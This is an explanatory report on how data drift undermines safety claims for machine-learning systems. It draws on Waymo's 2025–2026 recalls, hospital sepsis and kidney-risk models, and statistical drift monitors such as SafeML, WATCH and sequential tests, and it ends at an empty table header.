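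This limit is rarely useful for a strict safety claim. If the distance is 1%, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could rise by 1 in 100, which is 100 times the claimed rate. If tests support a rate of 1 in 20,000, the developer would have to show that the data have shifted by no more than 0.005% to keep the claim on this basis alone.

The actual effect is usually much smaller than the distance allows. In the YOLOv12 detector example, the new mix moves 30% of the people from clear daytime into rain or fog, a distance of 0.30 if nothing else changes, but recall fell by only 0.05. In the snow example, the distance is 0.9%, which would allow a failure rate of about 91 in 10,000. Bishop and Povyakalo's method gives about 10 in 10,000, because it also uses the 30 trials in snow, which show that the car does not fail there every time.

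Information about the model can tighten the limit on how much its risk could rise. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calculates this limit from the size of the shift, how much the loss changes with the model's output, and how much the output can change with the input. If images get only slightly darker and the model's output provably changes little with small changes in brightness, its risk cannot rise much. But the result holds only under covariate shift, where the right answer for each input stays the same.

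Total variation distance covers concept drift if engineers measure it on inputs and correct answers together. After deployment, they usually see only the inputs. When Wales lowered its default speed limit, engineers comparing street images from before and after the change would have measured a distance near zero, even though a large share of the correct answers had changed. This is one reason detecting harmful drift is a separate problem from calculating its possible effects.

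### When a threshold stops working

Many models give a score with each answer, and the system acts only if the score passes a threshold. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the images with a score of 0.4 show a pedestrian. Calibration depends on how common pedestrians are.

On the country road described earlier, a new bus stop raises the share of radar alarms caused by pedestrians from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The detector uses SMIRK's threshold of 0.448, so it rejects images that score 0.4. If its scores were well calibrated before the stop opened, 2 of these rejected images showed a pedestrian for every 3 that did not. The stop raises the odds that an alarm comes from a pedestrian elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9, so 22 now show a pedestrian for every 3 that do not, or about 88%. A claim that most rejected images close to the threshold are harmless has therefore become false, even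 though the detector misses the same fraction of pedestrians as before.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how thresholds behave under drift in models that act only when their confidence is high enough and pass the remaining cases on. In one set of experiments, a model sorts short user requests by intent, and some requests fit none of the model's known intents. The researchers aimed for at least 90% of the answers that pass the threshold to be right, with a statistical guarantee. When they raised the share of unfamiliar requests to 30% and kept the old threshold, only 75.3% of the answers that passed it were right.

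Reweighting the old data fixed this when the new mix was known exactly. Precision (the share of passing answers that are right) rose to 93.5%, but the model answered only 45.5% of requests. In practice, a developer has to estimate the mix. With estimated weights, the model answered 68.7% of requests at a precision of 86.7%, which is below the target.

Concept drift was worse. Reweighting by the inputs cannot correct it, because the right answers change while the inputs look the same. When Priye and colleagues introduced concept drift at a severity of 5%, newly labelled data brought precision back to 91.3%, but the model then answered only about half of the requests. At a severity of 10%, they could not certify any threshold, so the model would have had to decline every request.

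Their calculations also show that a claim can remain true but become too expensive to prove. Suppose a developer has to certify separately, for each of fifty groups of users, that the error rate is at most 10%. If a group's true rate is 5%, the developer needs about 450 labelled examples from that group for an 80% chance of certifying it. If drift raises the true rate to 9%, the claim still holds, but the developer needs 13,407 examples for the same chance.

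A study of electricity grids found even larger failures. Grid operators check whether losing any single line or generator would overload the rest of the grid. Full checks are slow, so operators can use a fast model to score each possible loss and skip the full check if the score is low enough. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) set the threshold on historical data so that at most 15% of the skipped cases would cause overloads. This worked on one test grid, but on two others the rate reached 50% to 86%. Reweighting the historical data requires knowing how the new data differ from it, which was unknown, so the proposed solution relies on full checks of a fresh sample.

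### When the requirements no longer fit

Assumptions about data also help determine what a system must be able to do. Salako and Muhammad describe how ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, rates each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises (exposure), and how well the people involved can control it. Together, these ratings determine how rigorously the developer has to build and check the system.

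Suppose a car manufacturer rates a hazard on unlit roads as rare because most of its customers live in cities. If the car then becomes popular in the countryside, the old exposure rating is wrong. A component may still pass every test that the manufacturer set for it, but those tests may now be too lenient, so the claim that its requirements are strict enough is no longer supported.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, lists several assumptions of this kind, including that the mix of situations in the evaluation represents real operation. Yang, Liu and colleagues write that earlier claims do not all lapse when a system goes into service, but "none of them is self-renewing".

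One of their examples is the distance that a robot must keep from people. The calculation uses the speeds of the person and the robot, the reaction time, the braking power, and allowances for safety and for errors in measuring positions. With the original values, the robot needs 1.90 metres. If the reaction time increases by 0.06 seconds, braking gets weaker (for instance, because of a heavier load or a slippery floor), and the position sensors become less accurate, the required distance grows to 2.86 metres. If the robot keeps 2 metres away, the claim that it keeps at least 1.90 metres is still true, and the measurements support it. But the argument's conclusion that the robot can stop in time is now false. Someone who checks only the measured distance against the old limit would find nothing wrong.

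### Safeguards that fail together

Safety cases often rely on a second safeguard to catch the failures of the first. If each safeguard fails one time in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. A developer who assumes independence therefore needs only hundreds of trials for each safeguard, instead of tens of thousands for the pair. But the developer must also show that the failures are independent, and whether they are depends on the data.

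Suppose a car can detect an obstacle with either of two sensors. In clear weather, each misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and in fog each misses 1 in 10. Assume that their failures are independent within each type of weather. The figures are invented, but the pattern is general:

| Share of fog | One sensor misses | Both miss, if independent overall | Both really miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 in 10,000 | 0.04 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
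| 10% | 109 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |

Fog makes both sensors worse at once, so multiplying their overall failure rates underestimates how often both miss an obstacle, even before any drift. When fog becomes ten times as common, each sensor misses between five and six times as many obstacles, but the number that both miss rises tenfold. A developer who tested the sensors only in clear weather might find good evidence that they fail independently, but that evidence would not apply in fog.

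Reliability engineers have long known that two channels may fail together. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo study systems that work as long as either of two channels works. The assessor states how probable it is that the two channels together are no worse than independent ones, instead of assuming independence. Drift is a reason to reconsider both this probability and the failure rate of each channel.

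The two safeguards may also depend on the same test data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) proposes a monitor that switches from a learned controller to a simpler, verified one when it detects danger. The monitor's thresholds are set using test data. If that data no longer resembles real use, the controller can become less reliable at the same time as the monitor starts to miss its errors.

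A safeguard against unfamiliar data can itself cause failures, as SMIRK's outlier filter did when it rejected images of the construction worker. New styles of clothing could also cause the filter to reject images of pedestrians, even if the detector recognised every pedestrian.

Kläs and colleagues show how much a safety argument can depend on such a monitor. In a test with about 200 failures of the stop-sign detector, their hypothetical monitor catches 85, which supports a claim, at 99.99% confidence, that it catches at least about 30% of failures. If the developer relies on this claim, the detector can have a failure rate of up to 0.0021 in testing, instead of 0.0015, and still meet the target of 0.002 for failures without a warning. Suppose the detector's failure rate in testing is 0.0020. With the monitor, the estimated rate of failures without a warning is 0.0019, just within the target.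 If drift produces a new kind of failure that the monitor does not recognise, the developer can no longer rely on the claim, and the estimate rises to 0.0025, even if the detector's own failure rate has not changed.

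## What has happened when conditions changed around deployed systems?

The most detailed public record of a deployed system encountering conditions it handled badly comes from Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. When Waymo recalls its cars over a safety defect, it must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The report gives the number of vehicles, a chronology and the company's own description of the defect. Because Waymo owns the cars, it can usually carry out a recall without taking them to a garage, by sending them new software or barring them from certain roads.

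Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued at least five recalls, and a power cut in San Francisco overwhelmed the staff who help its cars remotely. Data drift explains only some of these events. In others, Waymo had extended its service into new conditions or changed its software, or a rare situation exposed a gap that had been in the system from the start.

| Date | Event | Scale | Most likely origin |
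|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Recall: cars pass stopped school buses | 3,067 vehicles | Waymo changed its software |
| 20 December 2025 | Power cut in San Francisco | Over 7,000 dark traffic lights crossed | The world changed |
| May 2026 | Recall: cars drive into floods on faster roads | 3,791 vehicles | Gap from the start |
| June 2026 | Recall: cars enter freeway construction zones | 3,871 vehicles | The service moved onto freeways |
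| November 2026 | Recall: cars enter closed freeway lanes | 4,488 vehicles | The service moved onto freeways |
| November 2026 | Recall: cars mishandle police hand signals | 4,488 vehicles | Probably a gap from the start |

The vehicle numbers include every car with the affected software, but far fewer cars drove incorrectly. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and followed 13 listed entries into construction zones.

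### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and many of its traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights. Occasionally, a car sends a request for a human to confirm its choice before it crosses. That Saturday, so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

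Requests that are harmless one at a time can cause long delays when many arrive together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. On a normal day 2 arrive each minute and are answered almost at once. The staff would still keep up at 8 a minute. If a power cut raises the rate to 15, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After an hour 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front of the queue. The success of Waymo's procedure in smaller power cuts was therefore poor evidence that it would work in a large one, because the delay stays short until requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, and then grows for as long as they do.

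The previous section's formula for a system's overall failure rate treats the failure rate at a dark traffic light as fixed, but here the rate depended on how many other cars were at dark lights at the same time. A developer could test a single car at thousands of dark lights without finding the problem.

The growth of Waymo's fleet contributed to the problem, along with the power cut. Waymo set up the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and after the power cut it began "refining them to match our current scale". With a few dozen cars on the road, the staff could probably have answered every request even if all the traffic lights in the city had failed. The assumption that requests come one at a time became weaker with every car Waymo added, but no single addition would have looked like a change to the safety argument. Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information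 about regional power cuts, so that they can cross intersections with dark traffic lights more decisively and need less confirmation.

Waymo's figure of 7,000 counts only successful crossings, so it does not give a failure rate. The company did not publish how many cars got stuck, how many requests they sent or how long the answers took. If there had been no failures, 7,000 crossings would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 2,300, by the calculation in the previous section.

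### School buses: the software changed and the buses did not

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began to break this rule. In one case NHTSA investigated, a car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, attributes this to a software change rather than data drift, although the school year had just started and there were more school buses on the road. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had features that stop them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and these had worked with the old prediction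 function for years. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the way.

This was a controlled change, and the usual tools for such changes helped. Waymo's monitoring of its cars detected the first known case on 22 September. In October engineers investigated the rising number of cases and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of schedule, and by 17 November every affected car had it. NHTSA lists 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Still, the change had passed whatever tests Waymo ran before release, and the update was not complete until eight weeks after the first case.

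The correction may not have been enough. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes the regulator's finding that most of the incidents happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the filing, adds that NHTSA keeps the total number confidential and that the query is not a finding that the fix failed. It also notes that Waymo reports no citations since March 2026.

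"Most" is hard to interpret without the total or the dates. The faulty behaviour lasted eight weeks, from the first known case to the end of the update, and about fifty more weeks passed before NHTSA opened its query. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most came after the update, but the weekly rate fell by about three quarters. The update looks less effective if the incidents stopped at the beginning of March, as Waymo's statement about citations might suggest. The second period would then be only about fifteen weeks long, and the weekly rate must have stayed above half its earlier level for most incidents to fall within it. If the fleet was growing, either result would look better per mile. The fifteen-week result would look worse after allowing for the Christmas holidays, when school buses don't run.

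It is also unclear whether the later incidents have the same cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is examining cases in Austin, Texas, from 12 and 14 January 2026, and has not yet determined their probable cause. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) describes a violation that occurred after a human remote assistant in Michigan misidentified a school bus. Better software for predicting other drivers would not prevent a mistake like that, so the safety argument would also need a claim about how reliably remote staff recognise what a car's cameras show.

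### Floods and police officers

Floods and police officers directing traffic existed long before driverless cars. If a car handles them badly, it is more likely that the developer never provided for them properly than that conditions changed.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this defect in Waymo's cars, which may slow for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping. A claim that the car detects floodwater would have held that day, because the failure was in how the car responded to the water.

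The recall covers vehicles produced since March 2022, so the gap may have existed for four years. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. Very few of those miles can have been on flooded roads with high speed limits, and the rest provide almost no evidence about how the cars handle such roads. Floods could also have become more common for the fleet if the service expanded into wetter places. The recall report does not give the location of the flood, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

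The hand-signal recall of November 2026 followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at a junction until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The car apparently obeyed the signal only while it could see the person giving it. A test set of images or short clips of officers would not expose this fault, because the officer is in view in all of them. The test would need a longer sequence in which something, such as a van, hides the officer while the instruction still applies.

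Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Police officers rarely direct traffic at junctions, but a power cut the previous December made this common for a weekend because traffic lights had failed. A single change can therefore make several difficult situations more common at once. A developer who tests separately for dark traffic lights and for police officers could fail to test junctions that have both, along with heavy traffic that blocks the view.

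### Freeways

Waymo's cars drove mainly on city streets until the company began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025 (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). That month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operational design domain for the service, according to a letter from Waymo to another state regulator. Unlike the power cut, this change was one the company had chosen and prepared for. The trouble came from roadworks, which freeways have always had.

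According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put countermeasures in place. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to issue a recall.

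The report gives two reasons, which could apply separately or together. The cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first is a familiar detection failure. In the second case, a car might recognise the cones and still drive between them to avoid, say, a slow lorry. Moving into a coned-off space at low speed may often be the safer choice on a city street, but it is dangerous at freeway speed with people working behind the cones. When a service moves into new conditions, its old rules for weighing one danger against another can become wrong even if its detector is as accurate as before.

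The new software was better at recognising construction zones, changed the priorities and slowed the cars whenever they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures, which the cars in Phoenix had lacked or had not used. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises Waymo's next filing with NHTSA, which lists eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Within days, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. Rivers dates these entries to 9 November.

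California's regulator describes a very similar event on a different day. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. If this is the same event, one of the dates is wrong, and if 5 November is correct, the event happened before the update. If there were two events, at least one shows that the update was insufficient. On 6 November another Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

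The regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways starting 11 November. Its reason was that the cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 19 November Waymo filed the closed-lane and hand-signal recalls together. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy.

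The problem continued after the June update, which Waymo had considered good enough to resume service, but the evidence does not show that the update had no effect. The June recall lists 13 entries over 38 days, from 11 April to 18 May, and the November recall lists 11 over 40 days. If the cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn, though, the rate per mile fell by more than half. Waymo was also restricting freeway driving for part of the spring period, which would have kept that count down. Both periods begin and end with incidents, so they overstate the rate.

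### Withdrawal as a response

Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents in the spring. In November it tried a software update first, and stopped freeway rides only after California had barred its cars from freeways. It then stopped them in all five markets where it offered them (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), although California's order applied only to the first two. Its restrictions after the April flood were narrower. On the day of the incident, it changed what its report to NHTSA calls the "approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood.

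Withdrawal shrinks the operational design domain that the safety case must cover. The developer no longer needs the claims about freeways, so the failed evidence for them does not matter for the moment. Withdrawal is also much faster than collecting new evidence. Waymo withdrew less than a day after the flood, but it was still developing the final remedy when it filed its report more than two weeks later.

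A developer can only exclude conditions that the system can recognise in advance. Freeways are easy to exclude because every map shows them. Floods are harder because weather forecasts don't show which road will be under water, so the developer has to exclude more roads and more hours than necessary. Construction zones are harder still, because failing to recognise them was part of the defect. Waymo therefore stopped using freeways altogether to avoid the small part of them that was closed. In a power cut, the cars can do little except stop, and stationary cars were part of the problem during the San Francisco power cut.

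Withdrawing from freeways also changes the driving that remains. Passengers who used to cross the city by freeway now travel on ordinary streets, which have more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians per mile, so the overall failure rate can rise or fall. A developer who only deletes the freeway claims from the safety case would be relying on an outdated operational profile.

Deciding when to return to freeways is harder than deciding to leave them. Potter reports that California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to hazards such as construction zones and emergency vehicles, and that the state has set no date for a decision. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, which lets it collect evidence there without relying on the software alone.

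### Hospitals

Many American hospitals use software that reads patients' records and warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off one such model, made by Epic Systems, in April 2020. Covid-19 had changed who was in the hospital, and the model was producing spurious alerts.

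The inputs drifted here because the mix of patients changed. There was also concept drift, because symptoms no longer meant the same thing. Before the pandemic, a high fever in a hospital patient was a fairly good sign of a bacterial infection, but in the spring of 2020, many patients with a high fever had a virus instead.

Michigan was not the only hospital affected. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each hospital group's first Covid patients. Alerts per day rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of these alerts were probably justified, since the hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining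 patients were sicker on average. The study did not check how many alerts were right. Even if every alert is correct, a safety argument can fail if it assumes that a nurse responds to each one within a few minutes. Doubling the number of alerts per patient can make that assumption false, much as the surge in requests did for Waymo's remote staff.

Emergencies like this one are easy to notice. Researchers can study ordinary years by training a model on old records and testing it on later ones. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which patients would suffer sudden kidney damage during their stay. They trained the models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested each on admissions from the following nine years.

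All seven models remained as good as before at ranking patients by risk, so patients rated high-risk were still more likely to suffer kidney damage than those rated low-risk. But the models' estimates of the risk itself got worse, increasingly overestimating it as kidney damage became less common over the years. The error kept growing for the models based on regression, an older statistical method, but stayed small and stable for two machine-learning methods, random forests and neural networks.

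Whether nine years of drift would invalidate a safety case for these models depends on what the case claims. A hospital that checks the fifty patients with the highest scores each morning relies only on the ranking, which did not deteriorate. But if a hospital gives a drug to every patient whose estimated risk exceeds 10%, it relies on the estimate itself, and it would treat more and more patients whose true risk is below 10%. A study that reports only how well the models rank patients would show no decline at either hospital.

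A change in how a hospital keeps its records can damage a model's predictions far more than nine years of gradual change in the patients. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) tested models that predicted deaths in intensive care, using records from a Boston hospital that had replaced its record-keeping system in 2008. The test measured the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing. After the replacement, this probability fell by 0.29 for one type of model. The patients were much the same, but the new system recorded the same facts under different labels. When the researchers first grouped the entries into medical concepts, so that every way of recording a heart rate counted as a heart rate, the probability fell by only 0.06.

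Both of these studies tested models that no doctor was using, which makes the results easier to interpret. In a working hospital, a useful model changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model correctly warns that 100 patients will develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in 40 of them. The records will show 60 correct warnings and 40 false alarms. If the doctors get better at responding and prevent 60 cases the next year, the model will appear to have gotten worse. A hospital that tracks a deployed model therefore has to account for treatment before blaming drift for a decline. A model may also seem stable because a growing error and a change in treatment cancel out.

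### What a count of incidents can show

Incident reports are good evidence that a failure is possible. The seven cars between the cones show that Waymo's software could enter a closed lane. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly. The account of the power cut gives the number of successful crossings but not the number of failures.

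Waymo's school-bus citations should also be measured against the number of stopped school buses its cars encountered, rather than the miles they drove, because almost none of those miles were near a stopped school bus. The cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so the 12 citations came during roughly 18 million miles, or one for every 1.5 million. The rate per stopped bus would be 1.2% if the cars encountered 1,000 of them in that time, and 0.012% if they encountered 100,000. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report does not give the rates.

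The incidents were not independent either. The 13 construction-zone incidents that spring happened on only three days, and the AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports, has a single record for all of them, while the recall report lists them separately. On each of the two worst days, several cars running the same software behaved in the same way, and at least on 18 May they probably met the same roadworks. With 13 independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about half to 1.7 times the estimate, but with three it runs from a fifth to about three times. A fleet with identical software can have many incidents quickly without providing much information about how often the conditions behind them occur.

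The number of reported incidents also depends on who monitors the system. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations around its buses, according to a Reuters count cited in Bot Mutiny, and issued tickets for many of them. A city that does not monitor its buses would have reported few or none for the same behaviour. Systems that remain safe when conditions change get even less attention. Companies don't file a report when a car stops at a flooded road, and a hospital has little reason to publish that its model worked as well this year as last. A collection of reported incidents will therefore make drift look more harmful than it is on average, though it can also miss harm that nobody noticed.

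It is hard to tell from outside which claim in a safety case failed, if any, because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and the recall reports on school buses, floods and construction zones do not mention one. Three explanations usually fit the same incident. The safety case may have contained a false claim, such as "the car does not enter closed lanes". It may have had no claim about closed lanes. Or it may have allowed for a certain number of such entries, just as SMIRK's allows its detector to miss 7% of close images, and the actual number may have been within the limit.

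Waymo's overall record makes the third explanation plausible. Potter cites the company's figures of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. A claim that the cars are safer than people could therefore have remained true all year. But these figures count only crashes, so they omit cars that drive through construction zones without hitting anyone. They also pool all road users, whereas the danger from cars entering closed lanes falls mostly on the people who work there. As with the construction worker in SMIRK's tests, a small group can face a high risk even when the average is good, and the safety case would need a separate claim about that group to reveal it.

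## Can harmful drift be detected in time?

Incidents revealed most of the failures in the previous section. Statistical monitors are meant to detect problems sooner. Some compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference sample from testing, some flag single inputs that look unfamiliar, and some track how often the system fails. Monitors that use only inputs don't need correct answers to compare with the system's outputs, but they show only that the data have changed, not whether the change is harmful. Tracking failures shows harm, but only after some have happened.

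### Comparing recent inputs with a reference sample

SafeML is a set of tools for checking whether a model's inputs still resemble its training data. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, describe how it works:

1. Before release, the developers store the distribution of each feature of the training data, such as image brightness, separately for each class, such as each type of traffic sign.
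2. In use, a buffer collects recent inputs and sorts them by the class that the model assigned.
3. A program measures the distance between the stored and the recent distributions.
4. If the distance is below a limit, the system trusts the model. If it is slightly above, the system collects more data. If it is far above, the system calls a human operator or uses another fallback.

SafeML offers several distances for comparing training data with recent data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two datasets in the share of values below any given point. If 30% of the training images and 55% of the recent ones have a brightness below 50, the gap at 50 is 25 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values have moved, so it is 10 if every image becomes 10 units darker. The program then resamples the data many times to estimate how often chance alone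 would produce a distance this large (the p-value).

Early versions left users to choose the size of the buffer and the limit. Farhad and colleagues calculate the buffer size from the smallest difference that the monitor should notice. To set the limit, they start from the distance between the training data and the test inputs that the model got wrong. In a driving simulator, misclassified inputs lay further from the training data than correctly classified ones. But a limit based on known mistakes may be wrong for drift that causes different kinds of mistakes.

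A more recent version, *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025), simulates a convoy of cars that read speed-limit signs. SafeML flags a sign as unreliable if the p-value for any of the image's three colour channels is 0.01 or lower, and the car can then fall back to simpler cruise control. With a 1% chance of a false alarm in each channel, SafeML could flag up to 3% of ordinary signs.

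Drift detectors can find only large changes in small batches of data. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group and artificially raised the share of male patients to test a detector. It detected a 40% increase in batches of 4,000 X-rays, but none of the increases they tried in batches of 500. Sensitivity also varied between groups for reasons they could not explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was detectable, but an increase in those over 65 had to reach 30%. A large radiology provider may take days to produce 4,000 X-rays, and a small one may take months.

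### Flagging single unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs, such as SMIRK's outlier filter, can work on one input at a time instead of needing a batch. It scores how unusual each input is, and the system rejects any that score above a threshold. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for this score because, as *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) points out, neural networks can be completely confident and wrong.

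One way to get a score is to train a network that maps familiar images to points inside a small sphere. The further a new image's point is from the centre, the more unusual the image is.

These detectors respond immediately, but when unfamiliar images are rare, most of the alarms are false. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar ones, and 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Among 10,000 images, it will flag about 100 familiar ones and one unfamiliar one. For a camera running at ten images a second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds on average. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more unfamiliar images.

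Averaging each day's scores helps detect gradual drift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies a method from factories, where engineers plot a daily measurement and investigate when it leaves its normal range. In a simulation of 60 days with 100 medical images a day, the method detected a switch from adults' chest X-rays to children's. A shift of half a standard deviation in the typical score can't be detected from one image. But the average of 100 independent scores varies only a tenth as much as a single score, so the same shift is five standard deviations of the daily average.

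### Tracking the failure rate itself

If engineers learn the correct answers, they can test directly whether the failure rate has risen. But when an ordinary statistical test has a 5% false-alarm rate, that rate applies to only one check. If a team runs the test on fresh data every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that a team can check as often as it likes. The team first calculates an upper limit on the model's failure rate from the original test data. After each new labelled result, it calculates a lower limit on the average failure rate since monitoring began. These lower limits are set low enough that, with a stated probability, they all hold at once. The alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit from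 testing plus a tolerance. If the true average never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance of any false alarm stays below a chosen threshold, even if the data keep changing.

The method is designed to ignore harmless drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and looked for a 10% rise in errors. The only distortion that was consistently harmful was shifting the digit to one side, which is arguably the mildest to a human eye. In a separate test with fog on photographs, only the thickest of three levels was consistently harmful.

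Their simulations used 1,000 labelled examples to estimate the original error rate, which left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. A test with that margin can detect a 10-point fall in accuracy, but it is useless for checking a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting game to detect change faster. Each new labelled result gets a p-value based on how the model's error ranks in size against earlier errors. A program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the p-values will be unusually high or low. If nothing has changed, no strategy can expect a profit, and the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%, so a large profit is evidence of change.

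WATCH also adapts to mild changes in the inputs. If a hospital's patients become younger, it gives more weight to the model's earlier errors on young patients. A second betting game tests only the inputs, which helps to diagnose the cause of a change. If only the second game detects a change, WATCH has adapted to the drift and no alarm is needed. If both games detect one, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old data for WATCH to adapt. If only the main game detects one, that suggests concept drift.

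On three data sets with sudden concept drift, WATCH needed an average of about 115 to 190 labelled results to raise an alarm, compared with 475 to 813 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. The models predicted ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, so errors were far more common than the failures that most safety claims address. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their general theorem to add a missing condition on how drift may depend on the order of past data. The condition holds in the setting they tested.

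### How long it takes to notice a doubling

Suppose a system fails in 1 of 10,000 uses and the rate doubles to 2 in 10,000. A sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945 can be used to detect this change if both rates are known. The test keeps a score that starts at 1. Each failure doubles the score, because failures are twice as likely at the new rate. Each success multiplies it by about 0.9999, because successes are slightly less likely. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. If the rate has not changed, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most 5%.

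At the doubled rate, 10,000 uses bring two failures on average, which multiply the score by 4. The successes multiply it by about 0.37, so the net gain is a factor of about 1.47. It takes almost eight such rounds to reach 20. In general, for an old rate *p*₀, a new rate *p*₁ and a false-alarm limit *α*,

average number of uses ≈ ln(1/*α*) / [*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) − (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]

which gives about 78,000 uses and 16 failures. The table applies the same formula to other increases, with the test tuned to each one.

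| New rate (old rate: 1 in 10,000) | Uses before the alarm | Failures by then | Failures due to the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
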